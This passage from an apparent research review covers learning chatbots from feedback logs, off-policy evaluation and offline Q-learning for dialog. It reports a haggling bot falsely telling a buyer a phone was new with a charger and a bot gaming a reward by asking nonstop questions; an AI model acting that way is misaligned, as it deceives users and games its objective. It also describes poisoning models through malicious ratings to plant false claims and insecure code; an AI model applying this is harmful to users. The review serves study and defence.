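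The 94.4% comes from 213 conversations that had been safe up to that point, so it doesn't show how BlenderBot 3x behaves with hostile users. It doesn't measure the effect of user feedback alone either, because the reward model was also trained on crowdworker data and existing safety datasets.

The small-model trials included hostile conversations, and the reward model did not help with them. In the most adversarial ones, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training, even though safety was part of the reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward covered too many other qualities, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe. Training the model to decline politely in unsafe conversations, and penalising it for declining in safe ones, raised the share of safe replies to 99.6%, according to an updated safety classifier trained on data from the same deployment.

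The hostile conversations were useful for training that classifier because they contained unsafe text that the original classifier had missed. Its score on data from the deployment rose from 51 to 98 out of 100 after it trained on them. Hostile users can therefore be a good source of training data if someone else labels it.

### Poisoning a model with ratings

Ju and colleagues' trolls were simulated and rather clumsy. More recently, in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider what a competent attacker could do through an ordinary feedback button. Their attacker is a single user who can only send prompts and rate the replies. This user can't write the training text, but can steer the model towards a particular claim or habit and approve it whenever it appears. Many developers regard this risk as small because they assume everyone else's ratings will outweigh one person's.

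Hillel and colleagues tested this on open models with about 7 billion parameters, mixing 200 malicious ratings into a training set of 2,000. One target was the false claim that a made-up animal exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and 65% afterwards. With a false story about the stock market, 100 malicious ratings alongside 10,000 ordinary ones produced a success rate of 73%, compared with 34% without an attack. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings push it in unrelated directions and do little to cancel them.

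The effect was much weaker in open-ended answers. False facts did not appear in them at ordinary numbers of malicious ratings, and appeared in only 16% even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil. After 200 malicious ratings, the model wrote code with the intended security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely to use it. They tested no defences, and commercial systems may have safeguards that their small models lacked.

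Other work also finds that small amounts of bad data can be enough to compromise a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites one earlier study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a hidden harmful behaviour, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated the model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can only change labels, and shows that a well-planned attack can achieve the same result by changing fewer of them. It notes that existing defences have offered limited protection.

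Poisoned data looks particularly difficult to detect. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preference data for image generators. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs, detectors based on the reward caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with 5% for flagging pairs at random. The figure may differ for chatbots, but this is a poor result for a method that developers might be tempted to rely on.

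Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that doesn't try to work out which labels are false. For each pair of replies, it computes how far a flipped label could push the training:

s = β ‖ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)‖

Here ψ turns a prompt and a reply into a list of numerical features, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The score s is high when the two replies are very different. It doesn't depend on which reply the rater preferred, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. The developer removes the K pairs with the highest scores, or gives them less weight, before training.

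Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model trained with the defence can be from one trained on clean data, if the attacker has flipped at most K labels. The proof covers a simplified class of models, and the developer has to guess K. When there is no attack, the defence still removes honestly labelled pairs, which are presumably among the most informative.

### Is a delay a safeguard?

Delaying training allows evidence about each user to accumulate. A filter like that of Ju and colleagues has little evidence after a user's first rating but can often recognise a troll after ten. By then, a system that updates on every rating will already have learned from the first nine. The delay also gives developers time to pay for independent labels, which improved Meta's reward model more than filtering did.

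Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. He also suggests learning from what users do, because a later return or cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the user couldn't see during the conversation. He was writing about polite customers, but learning from behavior may also help against hostile users, since a purchase costs more to fake than a thumbs up.

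However, a delay before training does not protect people who are talking to the current model. BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate replies to its users even though it never learned from them live. Waiting also doesn't dilute an attack if the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share of the data. A longer collection period may help attackers by giving them more time to submit a few hundred ratings. A developer could limit how many ratings each user contributes, but an attacker could open many accounts, and a filter that relies on each user's record would then have very little data on each account.

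Testing before release can also miss the damage. Hillel and colleagues' models scored about the same after poisoning as before on a standard test of general knowledge, so a developer would have found the insecure code only by testing for it. Developers can test for well-known dangers in this way, but not for every false claim that someone might plant. Filtering out hostile users still lets through any harmful behaviour that sincere users reward.

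## What can a log of past conversations not teach?

Even without dishonest ratings, a log contains only users' reactions to the old system's replies. Retraining is meant to produce a system that replies differently, so the log's usefulness depends on how well it covers the new system's replies.

### Estimating a new policy from an old log

The standard way to estimate how well a new policy would have done in old conversations is inverse propensity scoring, which Kreutzer and colleagues describe for language systems. A propensity is the probability with which the logging policy gives a particular reply. The method weights each logged reward by the new policy's probability of the reply divided by the logging policy's, then takes the average:

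V(π) = (1/n) Σ r · π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The sum runs over the n logged conversations. Here x is the conversation so far, y the reply, r its reward, μ the logging policy and π the new one. If the new policy would give a reply twice as often as the logging policy did, each logged example of that reply counts double.

Suppose 1,000 users asked a bot the same question. It gave reply A 900 times and reply B 100 times, but never gave reply C. The developer is considering a policy that gives A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time:

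| Reply | Times given | Mean reward | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.6 | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| B | 100 | 0.8 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 0.64 |
| C | 0 | unknown | 0% | 0% | none | none |

The estimate is 0.76, as expected from 20% of 0.6 plus 80% of 0.8. But most of it comes from the 100 conversations that contain B. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000² / 6,444, or about 155. The log of 1,000 conversations therefore gives roughly as much information as 155 conversations with the new policy.

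The log can't provide a usable estimate for a policy that always gives C. Every logged reply has a weight of zero, so the formula returns zero whether C is excellent or terrible. A policy that gives B half the time and C half the time is more likely to mislead the developer, because its score of 0.4 looks like a real estimate. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the true value could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The developer can detect the problem from the weights, which should average about 1 but here average 0.5.

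### Logs without exploration

Production systems that always show the most likely reply make coverage worse. In the example, such a bot would have given A all 1,000 times, and the developer would learn nothing from the log about B or C.

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proves that it is not enough either for a log to contain many examples of every kind of reply. To adapt the proof to a chatbot, suppose half the users are beginners, who always get short answers, and half are experts, who always get detailed ones. The short answers always fail and the detailed ones always succeed. Each kind of answer fills half the log, but the developer can't tell from it whether swapping them would help, because no beginner got a detailed answer and no expert got a short one.

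Suppose a dialog system has always given experts detailed answers and novices short ones, and only the experts were satisfied. If detailed answers help only experts and short answers help nobody, swapping the two would fail every user. If detailed answers help everyone and short answers help only experts, the swap would satisfy every user. Both possibilities produce the same log, however many conversations the developer collects.

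The problem arises in this case because the bot's choice depended on the user. Langford and colleagues also prove that a log can be enough without any random choices if the system ignores the input when it picks an action and picks each action often enough. A bot that alternated between short and detailed answers would meet these conditions, and so would a company's rotation through several versions of its bot on a schedule unrelated to its users. The company could then evaluate any new policy that picks, for each user, one of the replies those versions would have given.

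Kreutzer and colleagues also cite *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) for the claim that learning is impossible without exploration, but that paper's main result is that developers can sometimes learn from the logs of a system that didn't deliberately randomize. If a system gave response A all Monday and response B all Tuesday, a developer can treat the log as if the system had picked each at random half the time. This requires that users and questions were similar on both days, and that the policies did not depend on the data used for the evaluation. A news event can break the first condition, and a developer breaks the second by retraining a bot on its own log and then evaluating it on the same log.

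Strehl and colleagues estimate the propensities from the log and set a floor under them to keep any weight from becoming enormous. If the propensities are correct, the estimate of a policy's value is never too high on average, but it can be far too low. In the example, a floor of 0.2 would halve the weight of B. A policy that always gives B would then score 0.4 and one that always gives A would score 0.6, so the developer would keep the worse reply. This error is fairly safe because it favors what users have already seen, but a very good policy whose replies are rare in the log goes unnoticed.

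Chatbots that draw their replies at random avoid strictly deterministic logging, and their developers can save the probability of each reply. But the probability of a long reply is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces. If a new model makes each of 200 pieces 5% less likely, the reply's weight (its new probability divided by its old one) is about 0.00004. If it makes each piece 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that these differences accumulate until the two models' likely replies hardly overlap and the weights are useless. The probabilities are also often unavailable when a developer can only reach the model through another company's service.

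### Four remedies and what they assume

Kreutzer and colleagues discuss four ways to learn from a log even if the system always gave its most likely reply. Every propensity is then 1, so training maximises the average of r · π(y | x), with no correction for how likely the old system was to give each reply.

Natural variation in what users write can partly replace exploration. A bot that always answers a given message the same way will still use a particular phrase in some contexts and not in others, and rewards can show where the phrase works. Developers of online advertising have seen this effect, because the same advertisement appears on many pages and to many people. This approach assumes that what works in one context also works in similar ones. That seems reasonable for translating a phrase, but less so for giving advice, where one detail of a user's situation can make an otherwise good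 answer dangerous.

Variation alone doesn't prevent a mathematical problem. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove that training can maximise the objective by giving every logged output with any positive reward a probability of 1. Suppose the log contains one reply with a reward of 0.9 and another, to a different question, with a reward of 0.1. The objective is

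(0.9 p₁ + 0.1 p₂) / 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the new policy's probabilities of the two replies. It is highest when both are 1, so training teaches the model to repeat a reply that the user disliked. This would not happen if the replies answered the same question, because raising one probability would then lower the other. But few prompts in a real log appear twice. Random logging doesn't solve the problem, which also affects inverse propensity scoring with varied weights.

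Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations. The objective becomes

(0.9 p₁ + 0.1 p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

which is 0.5 when both probabilities are 1 and rises to 0.9 when p₂ falls to zero. Self-normalisation also makes estimates steadier. If chance had given 110 users reply B in the earlier example, the plain formula would have returned 0.82, more than the mean reward of either reply. The self-normalised estimate would still have been 0.76. The price is a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

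However, self-normalisation has its own degenerate solution. A third reply with a reward of 0.85 would also lower the average, so training can remove it too, keeping only the replies with the highest reward. The formula also doesn't control where the removed probability goes. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler warn that it may go to outputs worse than the logged ones, making the new system worse than the old. Stopping training early helps, but the developer must then assume that a separate set of test examples will show when to stop.

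A reward baseline subtracts the average reward from each reward. If the average is 0.5, replies with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.4 and −0.4, and training discourages the second one. Without the baseline, a reply with a reward of zero has no effect on training. Subtracting an average makes sense only if rewards are comparable across conversations, which is doubtful if some questions are harder or some users harsher. A good answer to a hopeless question may get a below-average rating, and training will then discourage it. The baseline also doesn't show what a better reply would have been.

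The doubly robust estimator does suggest other replies, with the help of a reward model trained on the log. It uses the model's predictions for everything the new policy might reply, then corrects them with the errors the model made on logged replies:

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [ (r − r̂(x, y)) · π(y | x) / μ(y | x) + Σ r̂(x, y′) π(y′ | x) ]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and the inner sum runs over possible replies y′. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.7 for both A and B, and therefore 0.7 for the new policy. The prediction is 0.1 too high for A and 0.1 too low for B. Correcting these errors subtracts 0.02 for A and adds 0.08 for B, so the estimate is again 0.76.

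The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is right, as Levine and colleagues explain. But correct propensities help only with replies that the logging policy sometimes gives. If the policy never gives reply C and the reward model predicts 0.9 for it, the log has no example of C to correct that prediction, and training will shift the policy towards C based on a guess. Methods that learn long-term values have the same problem, called extrapolation error.

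*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) tested these remedies in a simulation, where they worked well together. A German–English translation system trained on other kinds of text translated talks, and each output was rewarded for its overlap with a human translation. The results were measured in BLEU, which scores such overlap from 0 to 100. Self-normalisation alone gained 0.7 points. Adding a reward model, with an adjustment for how much to trust it, raised the gain to 2.0, compared with 2.1 when the system had logged random outputs. Tuning directly on the human translations gained 2.8.

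The lack of exploration therefore hurt the results very little in this case. But the simulated rewards were consistent and measured the same thing as the final test, which may not be true of real users' ratings.

### When the ratings are mostly noise

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) ran a test using 148,000 star ratings from real users of the shopping site eBay. The users had rated 69,412 product titles that eBay's system had translated from English into Spanish. Half the titles had an average of five stars.

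Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their scores had no correlation with the users' (−0.05). One translation of a title for bean seeds averaged 1 star from users and 4.7 from the experts. The task was part of the problem, since the experts hardly agreed with one another either. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a shopper was rating the translation, the picture, the product or the whole purchase.

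They then trained a translation model that had never seen product titles:

| Training on the log | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Logged translations weighted by users' ratings | 28.2 |
| Logged translations weighted by randomised ratings | 28.2 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.5 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

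Real ratings were no more useful than random ones. The model gained about six points by imitating eBay's existing system, whichever translations the researchers picked, and the three imitation runs did not differ significantly. A doubly robust method raised the reward model's predicted ratings by 1.5 points but didn't improve the translations, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

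Shoppers' clicks were more informative than their ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded the model for using the shopper's search words. Imitation alone had raised a measure of this match from 46% to 63%, and the new reward raised it to 68%, with a slight gain in BLEU. Because shoppers were trying to find a product, their clicks were fairly good evidence that the title had made sense. A chatbot's developer may have no equally clear sign of success, especially for open-ended conversation.

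The eBay log had plenty of examples, but their ratings didn't measure translation quality, and better coverage would not have fixed that. Ratings of chatbots may be more reliable, as they were for BlenderBot 3, where crowdworkers agreed with users at least to some extent. A developer can check a log's ratings without much effort by having experts rate a sample again and by testing whether a model trained on randomised ratings performs just as well.

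### Why long conversations are harder

A user's reaction at the end of a conversation depends on every reply that led to it. To estimate how a new policy would have done, inverse propensity scoring therefore has to multiply the weights of all the turns:

w = π(y₁ | x₁) / μ(y₁ | x₁) × π(y₂ | x₂) / μ(y₂ | x₂) × … × π(y_T | x_T) / μ(y_T | x_T)

If the bot in the earlier example made the same choice between A and B independently at each turn, 1,000 logged one-turn conversations would be equivalent to about 155 conversations with the new policy. With two turns they would be equivalent to 24, and with three turns to about 4. A developer would need about 11,000 logged five-turn conversations to get the equivalent of one conversation with the new policy.

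This is why the developers of NJFun had only 5 to 15 matching calls to judge each standard design by, even with just two actions in each state. A language model has far more possible replies, so an exact match over several turns is much less likely.

Levine and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the variance. If rewards arrive during the conversation, the weight on each reward can leave out the turns that follow it, since a later reply can't affect an earlier reward. This doesn't help when the only rating comes at the end. Normalising the weights makes them steadier, but in many practical problems the variance is still too high. Reward models can reduce it further, but their mistakes may distort the estimate.

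A more promising approach directly estimates how much more often a given conversation history and reply would occur together under the new policy than in the log. This single ratio replaces the product of all the weights, which avoids much of the variance. The log must still contain conversations like those the new policy would have.

### Judging a new bot before release

The most encouraging results for dialog come from ENIGMA, a method that Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) present in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*. It estimates such ratios using a pretrained language model, which can identify similar conversations even when they are worded differently. It doesn't require the probabilities with which the old systems gave their replies.

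In one test, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 flight-booking bots and scored them. ENIGMA then estimated each bot's score from the logs of the other 23. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, compared with 0.73 for a method that had the bots talk to a simulated customer. Among the better bots, where a developer's choice is harder, the correlations were 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulation.

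The results depended heavily on what the logs covered. In a second test with 29 bots made for casual chat, the correlation was 0.97 with the full logs and 0.73 with a tenth of the data. It fell to 0.65 when Jiang and colleagues removed the logs of bots similar to the one being evaluated. They had avoided using conversations between human agents and customers to judge the booking bots, because human agents almost never fail to book the right ticket. Those conversations therefore contain little evidence about what happens after a bot makes a mistake.

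High correlations are also easier to get when some bots are much worse than others, and they don't guarantee that the estimated scores are accurate. In the translation simulation, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler used 10,000 randomly logged outputs to estimate the quality of a better system. The average error ranged from about 1 to 8 BLEU points, depending on the method and the kind of text. The better system was about 3 points ahead of the system that produced the log, so most of these errors were larger than the difference a developer would want to detect.

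Other methods do not use propensities. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a model to predict the long-term value of a fixed system's replies from stored dialogs, which may include conversations between people. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to simulate the results of a new agent's actions. Both can produce an estimate where the log has no matching conversation, but that estimate then depends on how well the learned model generalises.

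A developer can reduce the problem by evaluating only a few broad choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a health coach's choice of tool and reply style, not its exact wording. Even so, the researchers had to reconstruct the propensities, and their estimates for tools were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They evaluated each turn separately and did not claim to measure a policy's long-term value.

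To evaluate single replies, the developer can have the new model answer stored prompts and another language model grade the answers. The grader makes mistakes, so Xiang and colleagues correct it with human ratings of the old model's replies. They give the most weight to old replies that are close in meaning to what the new model writes, instead of comparing exact probabilities. Their method had lower error than the standard methods in their experiments. It assumes that the grader makes similar mistakes on replies with similar numerical representations, which might fail if one word separates safe from dangerous advice.

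Even a log with good coverage can give a biased picture of a model's quality if users choose which model to talk to. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like short summaries, choose a model known for writing them and rate it highly. The model's average rating reflects the tastes of the people who chose it as well as its quality, and collecting more such ratings doesn't remove the bias.

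Jin and Syrgkanis's solution combines a small experiment, which assigns models to users at random, with new outputs that the candidate models write for stored prompts. The experiment shows how users in general rate different outputs, and the new outputs show what each model would write. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to compare models on single replies, as long as the experiment covers the kinds of output being compared. The large log only makes the estimates more precise. The proof doesn't extend to conversations of several turns, where the user's next message depends on the model's last reply.

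## How can reinforcement learning from logs avoid untested replies?

A wrong estimate for a reply that isn't in the log does more harm in training than in evaluation. Evaluation scores one chosen policy, but training searches for the replies with the highest estimates, and many of those rank highest only because their estimates are wrong.

Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots offline to reduce the risk of users teaching them harmful behavior, and they developed a method for avoiding untested replies. They called it Way Off-Policy learning because the bots that produced the log differed so much from the one being trained. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version.

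### Why Q-learning overrates unfamiliar words

Way Off-Policy learning is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. Here an action is one word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the state is the conversation up to that word. For each word it takes from the log, the training program computes a target value, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest value the network gives any possible next word. It then moves the network's estimate part of the way towards that target. If the word ends a reply, the program adds the user's response to the conversation and uses the highest value for the first word of the bot's next reply. A reward late in the conversation can therefore raise the values of earlier words.

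The network estimates a value for each of the 20,000 possible next words, but the log shows what happened after only one of them. Suppose every next word is really worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20,000 estimates will be about 4. With eight possible actions, which Jaques and colleagues give as typical of a game, the highest would be about 1.4.

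The inflated estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous word, and so on back through the conversation. If taking the maximum adds an error e each time, the values settle at γe / (1 − γ) above their true level, which is e when γ is 0.5 and 99e when γ is 0.99.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and gave three related causes. The data may lack an action, have too few examples to show what usually follows it, or be so dominated by other actions that the network fits this one badly.

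Experiments on a simulated hopping robot demonstrated the problem. Two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one of them chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent that learned from an expert's data soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, because it overrated them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

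In live learning, these overestimates can be useful. A bot that overrates a phrase will use it and lower the estimate when users react badly, although this means some users will get a bad reply. A bot that learns only from a log cannot correct the error during training, so users will get the untested reply after release unless testing catches it.

### Staying close to a language model

Jaques and colleagues' main remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the new policy π close to a language model p, which had learned from ordinary text before any reinforcement learning. Training maximises

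L = E[r] / c − KL(π ‖ p)

where E[r] is the expected reward and c controls how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. For a single word a in state s, this adds up three terms:

r / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

The middle term favours words that the language model considers likely. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 10% and another 0.001%. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 9.2. Jaques and colleagues set c = 2, so the unlikely word would need about 18 more points of reward to make up the difference. The last term rewards variety, because it is large when the policy gives a word a low probability. Without it, a dialog model can easily end up repeating a few safe phrases.

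The method also estimates future reward cautiously. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, so running the same network several times gives different estimates. Jaques and colleagues took the lowest of five. If the estimates for a familiar word are 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, the method uses 0.58. If the estimates for an unfamiliar word are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, it uses 0.2. The familiar word therefore scores higher, even though its average estimate is lower.

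They also tried a soft version of Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a sum over all the possible next words:

Ψ(s, a) = r / c + log p(a | s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

Each Ψ includes log p, so the sum weights every next word by its probability under the language model. Suppose that, before log p is added, one next word has a value of 1 and a probability of 99.9%, while another has a mistaken value of 5 and a probability of 0.1%. A plain maximum of these values would return 5, but the soft version returns about 1.05.

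The competing method in their experiment was DBCQ, adapted from a method by Fujimoto and colleagues. It draws several candidate words from the language model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This makes very unlikely words rare in its replies, but the language model doesn't affect the value estimates.

### What happened when people talked to the bots

To collect a log, Jaques and colleagues trained over 40 chatbots on film dialog and Reddit conversations and put them on a website where people could chat with them. This produced 46,061 exchanges, of which 45,179 remained after they removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid inputs.

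Users could vote each reply up or down, but few did so often enough to provide a good training signal. Jaques and colleagues therefore computed 30 automatic measures and kept eight that were higher for replies with upvotes. Two measured how positive the user's reaction was, according to a model trained to predict emojis, and whether it contained laughter such as "ha" or "lol". Another two measured how similar the bot's reply was to the user's message. The other four rewarded the bot for asking questions, expressing positive sentiment and not repeating itself within a reply or a conversation. These four made up half of the total reward, so a bot could raise its score considerably without getting a better reaction from users.

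For the test, 80 new people recruited through Mechanical Turk each talked to seven or eight bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The total therefore runs from 5 to 35:

| Bot | Total rating | Diversity | Positive reactions from users (0 = average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
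| Plain Q-learning with the lowest of five estimates | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| DBCQ | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| KL penalty with ordinary Q-learning | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty with soft Q-learning | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The bot trained with plain Q-learning learned to exploit the reward for questions. It asked one in every turn and kept going until it reached the 30-word limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The KL penalty prevented most of this nonsense, and the two bots that used it were significantly better than the others trained by reinforcement learning. The cautious estimate alone made little difference, and neither ordinary nor soft Q-learning was clearly better.

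DBCQ did badly because its value network drifted away from the language model during training. By the end, the network gave unrealistic values to ordinary language, so DBCQ often picked the wrong candidate. Jaques and colleagues also had to leave out a component of the original method that doesn't work with words, which may have put DBCQ at a disadvantage.

But people still preferred the language model that had had no reinforcement learning. It scored 3.85 points higher than the best trained bot, a difference too large to put down to chance. Diversity accounts for 1.40 of those points, more than any other scale. The trained bots repeated themselves more, even though avoiding repetition made up 30% of their reward. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small, so the bots kept returning to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in it.

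The rewards were also a poor guide to what people wanted. Bots trained with the KL penalty became more cheerful, polite and supportive, and users sent them more positive messages and laughed more than with the original language model, yet rated them lower. When Jaques and colleagues trained bots on one reward at a time, each got a higher total rating than the soft Q-learning bot trained on all eight rewards. The best, rewarded only for avoiding repetition, scored 15.48, about the same as the original model.

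A second experiment, with a better language model, had similar results. The original model scored 18.59, the two KL methods 13.98 and 14.67, and the others between 10.58 and 11.91. The 2019 paper had already reported the trained bots' scores, but it left the original model out of its table and mentioned only in a footnote that quality ratings had not improved.

The discount factor may have limited the method's ability to plan. Jaques and colleagues used γ = 0.5, and if this applies to every word, as their equations imply, a reward ten words away counts for only about a thousandth of its full value. Training would then give little weight to how the conversation goes several turns later, though accounting for later turns is supposed to be an advantage of Q-learning over judging each reply separately.

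Learning with the KL penalty can still improve on the policy that produced the data. Way Off-Policy learning did so on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm. These tasks have few actions and an exact reward, whereas the chatbots had 20,000 actions and a reward made up of rough proxies.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a KL penalty makes Q-learning from a dialog log much less destructive. It is weaker evidence for the safety argument that motivated the work, because none of the five rating scales covered harmful replies and the experiment had no bot trained on live users for comparison.

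### Later methods that learn values from dialog logs

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied Q-learning to whole replies instead of single words. Its bot played the seller in haggling dialogs based on Craigslist advertisements. A language model, GPT-2, wrote five possible replies, the program combined these with five possible prices, and a value network scored the combinations. The bot favoured high-scoring ones.

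Training applied the same restriction when estimating the value of the best next reply, considering only candidates from the language model and prices close to those in the data. This reduces overestimation, because the highest of a few noisy estimates is usually less inflated than the highest of thousands. It doesn't eliminate overestimation, because the language model can still produce a fluent sentence that no seller in the log wrote.

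Verma and colleagues tested three versions with different kinds of caution. One only restricted the candidate replies, another also lowered the values of replies outside the data, and a third kept prices close to earlier offers. All three performed similarly against simulated buyers, closing between 80% and 89% of deals and earning about two thirds of the list price on average. The language model alone closed 33% and earned about a fifth of the list price.

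Unlike Jaques and colleagues' bots, this one also got higher ratings from people than its language model did. Sixteen people haggled with both and gave the bot a total of 15.84 out of 20, compared with 12.84 for the language model. The study was small, but the bot may have done better than theirs because the sale price gives a direct measure of success, whereas Jaques and colleagues had to guess what makes a good conversation.

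A clear reward can still encourage bad behavior. In a sample conversation, the bot selling a phone told the buyer that it came with a charger and was only a month old, though the advertisement mentioned neither. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not favor truthful replies.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, returned to scoring single words but avoided taking a maximum over all of them. Their method, ILQL, learns Q, the value of a particular next word, and V, a high but realistic value for the conversation so far. It learns V only from words that appear in the log, and it penalizes an estimate that is too low more than one that is equally too high. If the penalty is nine times as large, V settles near the top of the logged values.

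When the bot writes a reply, it adjusts the probabilities of an ordinary language model, π_β, which imitates the log:

π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

A word becomes more likely if its Q value is above V and less likely if it is below. ILQL also lowers the Q values of words that the log doesn't contain, because the language model may still give them a small probability.

Snell and colleagues compared several methods on a game in which a bot asks questions to identify a hidden picture. The bot lost points for each turn and for questions that led to a yes or no answer. ILQL scored −5.57. The soft Q-learning method from Way Off-Policy learning scored −10.05, only slightly better than the −10.85 from imitating the log.

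However, a much simpler method scored −5.91. It estimated how well the logged conversations had turned out after each word and favoured words that had led to better outcomes, without repeated maximisation. Most of the gain therefore came from using the rewards at all, and little from long-term planning. The bot's partner was simulated, so the game measures how well each method optimises a reward, not whether people would like the result.

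### What has replaced Q-learning

Q-learning from dialog logs has remained a research method. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the huge number of possible outputs is the main reason value-based methods such as Q-learning are not central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. Some researchers still use these methods. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes ILQL as one of two popular ways to learn from a fixed set of conversations.

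Some evidence also favours Q-learning. On a planning task, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that Q-learning worked roughly as well with another policy's data as with its own, and kept the model's outputs varied. But this required rewards for intermediate steps. Accuracy fell almost to zero when only the final outcome was rewarded, and many chat logs have at best a rating at the end.

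The KL penalty has been far more successful. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits the 2019 paper by Jaques and colleagues with the idea of using a copy of the initial model to restrain training. The standard objective for RLHF, as given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the Way Off-Policy objective with β in place of c, except that r now usually comes from a reward model that scores whole replies.

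Other developers avoid estimating the value of unseen replies. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains a model to imitate logged conversations, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. This removes the step that caused the problem, taking the maximum over estimated values, but the trained model depends heavily on the log.

*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the rest of each logged conversation, instead of a value estimate, to reward a bot's questions. The bot, from a team at Alibaba, asks customers about symptoms before recommending a medicine. For each point in a conversation between a pharmacist and a patient, a language model lists the important facts the pharmacist went on to learn. The bot gets a full reward for a question that aims at one of those facts, half for a relevant but less precise one, and nothing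 for an irrelevant one. It also has to learn when to stop, so it gets no reward for even a good question once the pharmacist would have finished.

Because the bot writes its own questions in training, it can learn questions that aren't in the log, as long as they seek information that a pharmacist sought. On 400 test conversations, the share of its questions that hit a target precisely rose from 13% to 41%, and it recognised when to stop in 93% of cases, up from 16%. The method needs logs of experts at work, and the bot can pick up the experts' habits. Wei and colleagues note that pharmacists tend to finish after three to five turns and may omit an important safety question.

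Alibaba then released a larger version to thousands of users a day. In a four-week test, this version collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and customers were 1.87 times as likely to buy something as in past conversations with human staff. The comparison with human staff was not randomised, and the sales figure doesn't show whether people bought the right medicine.

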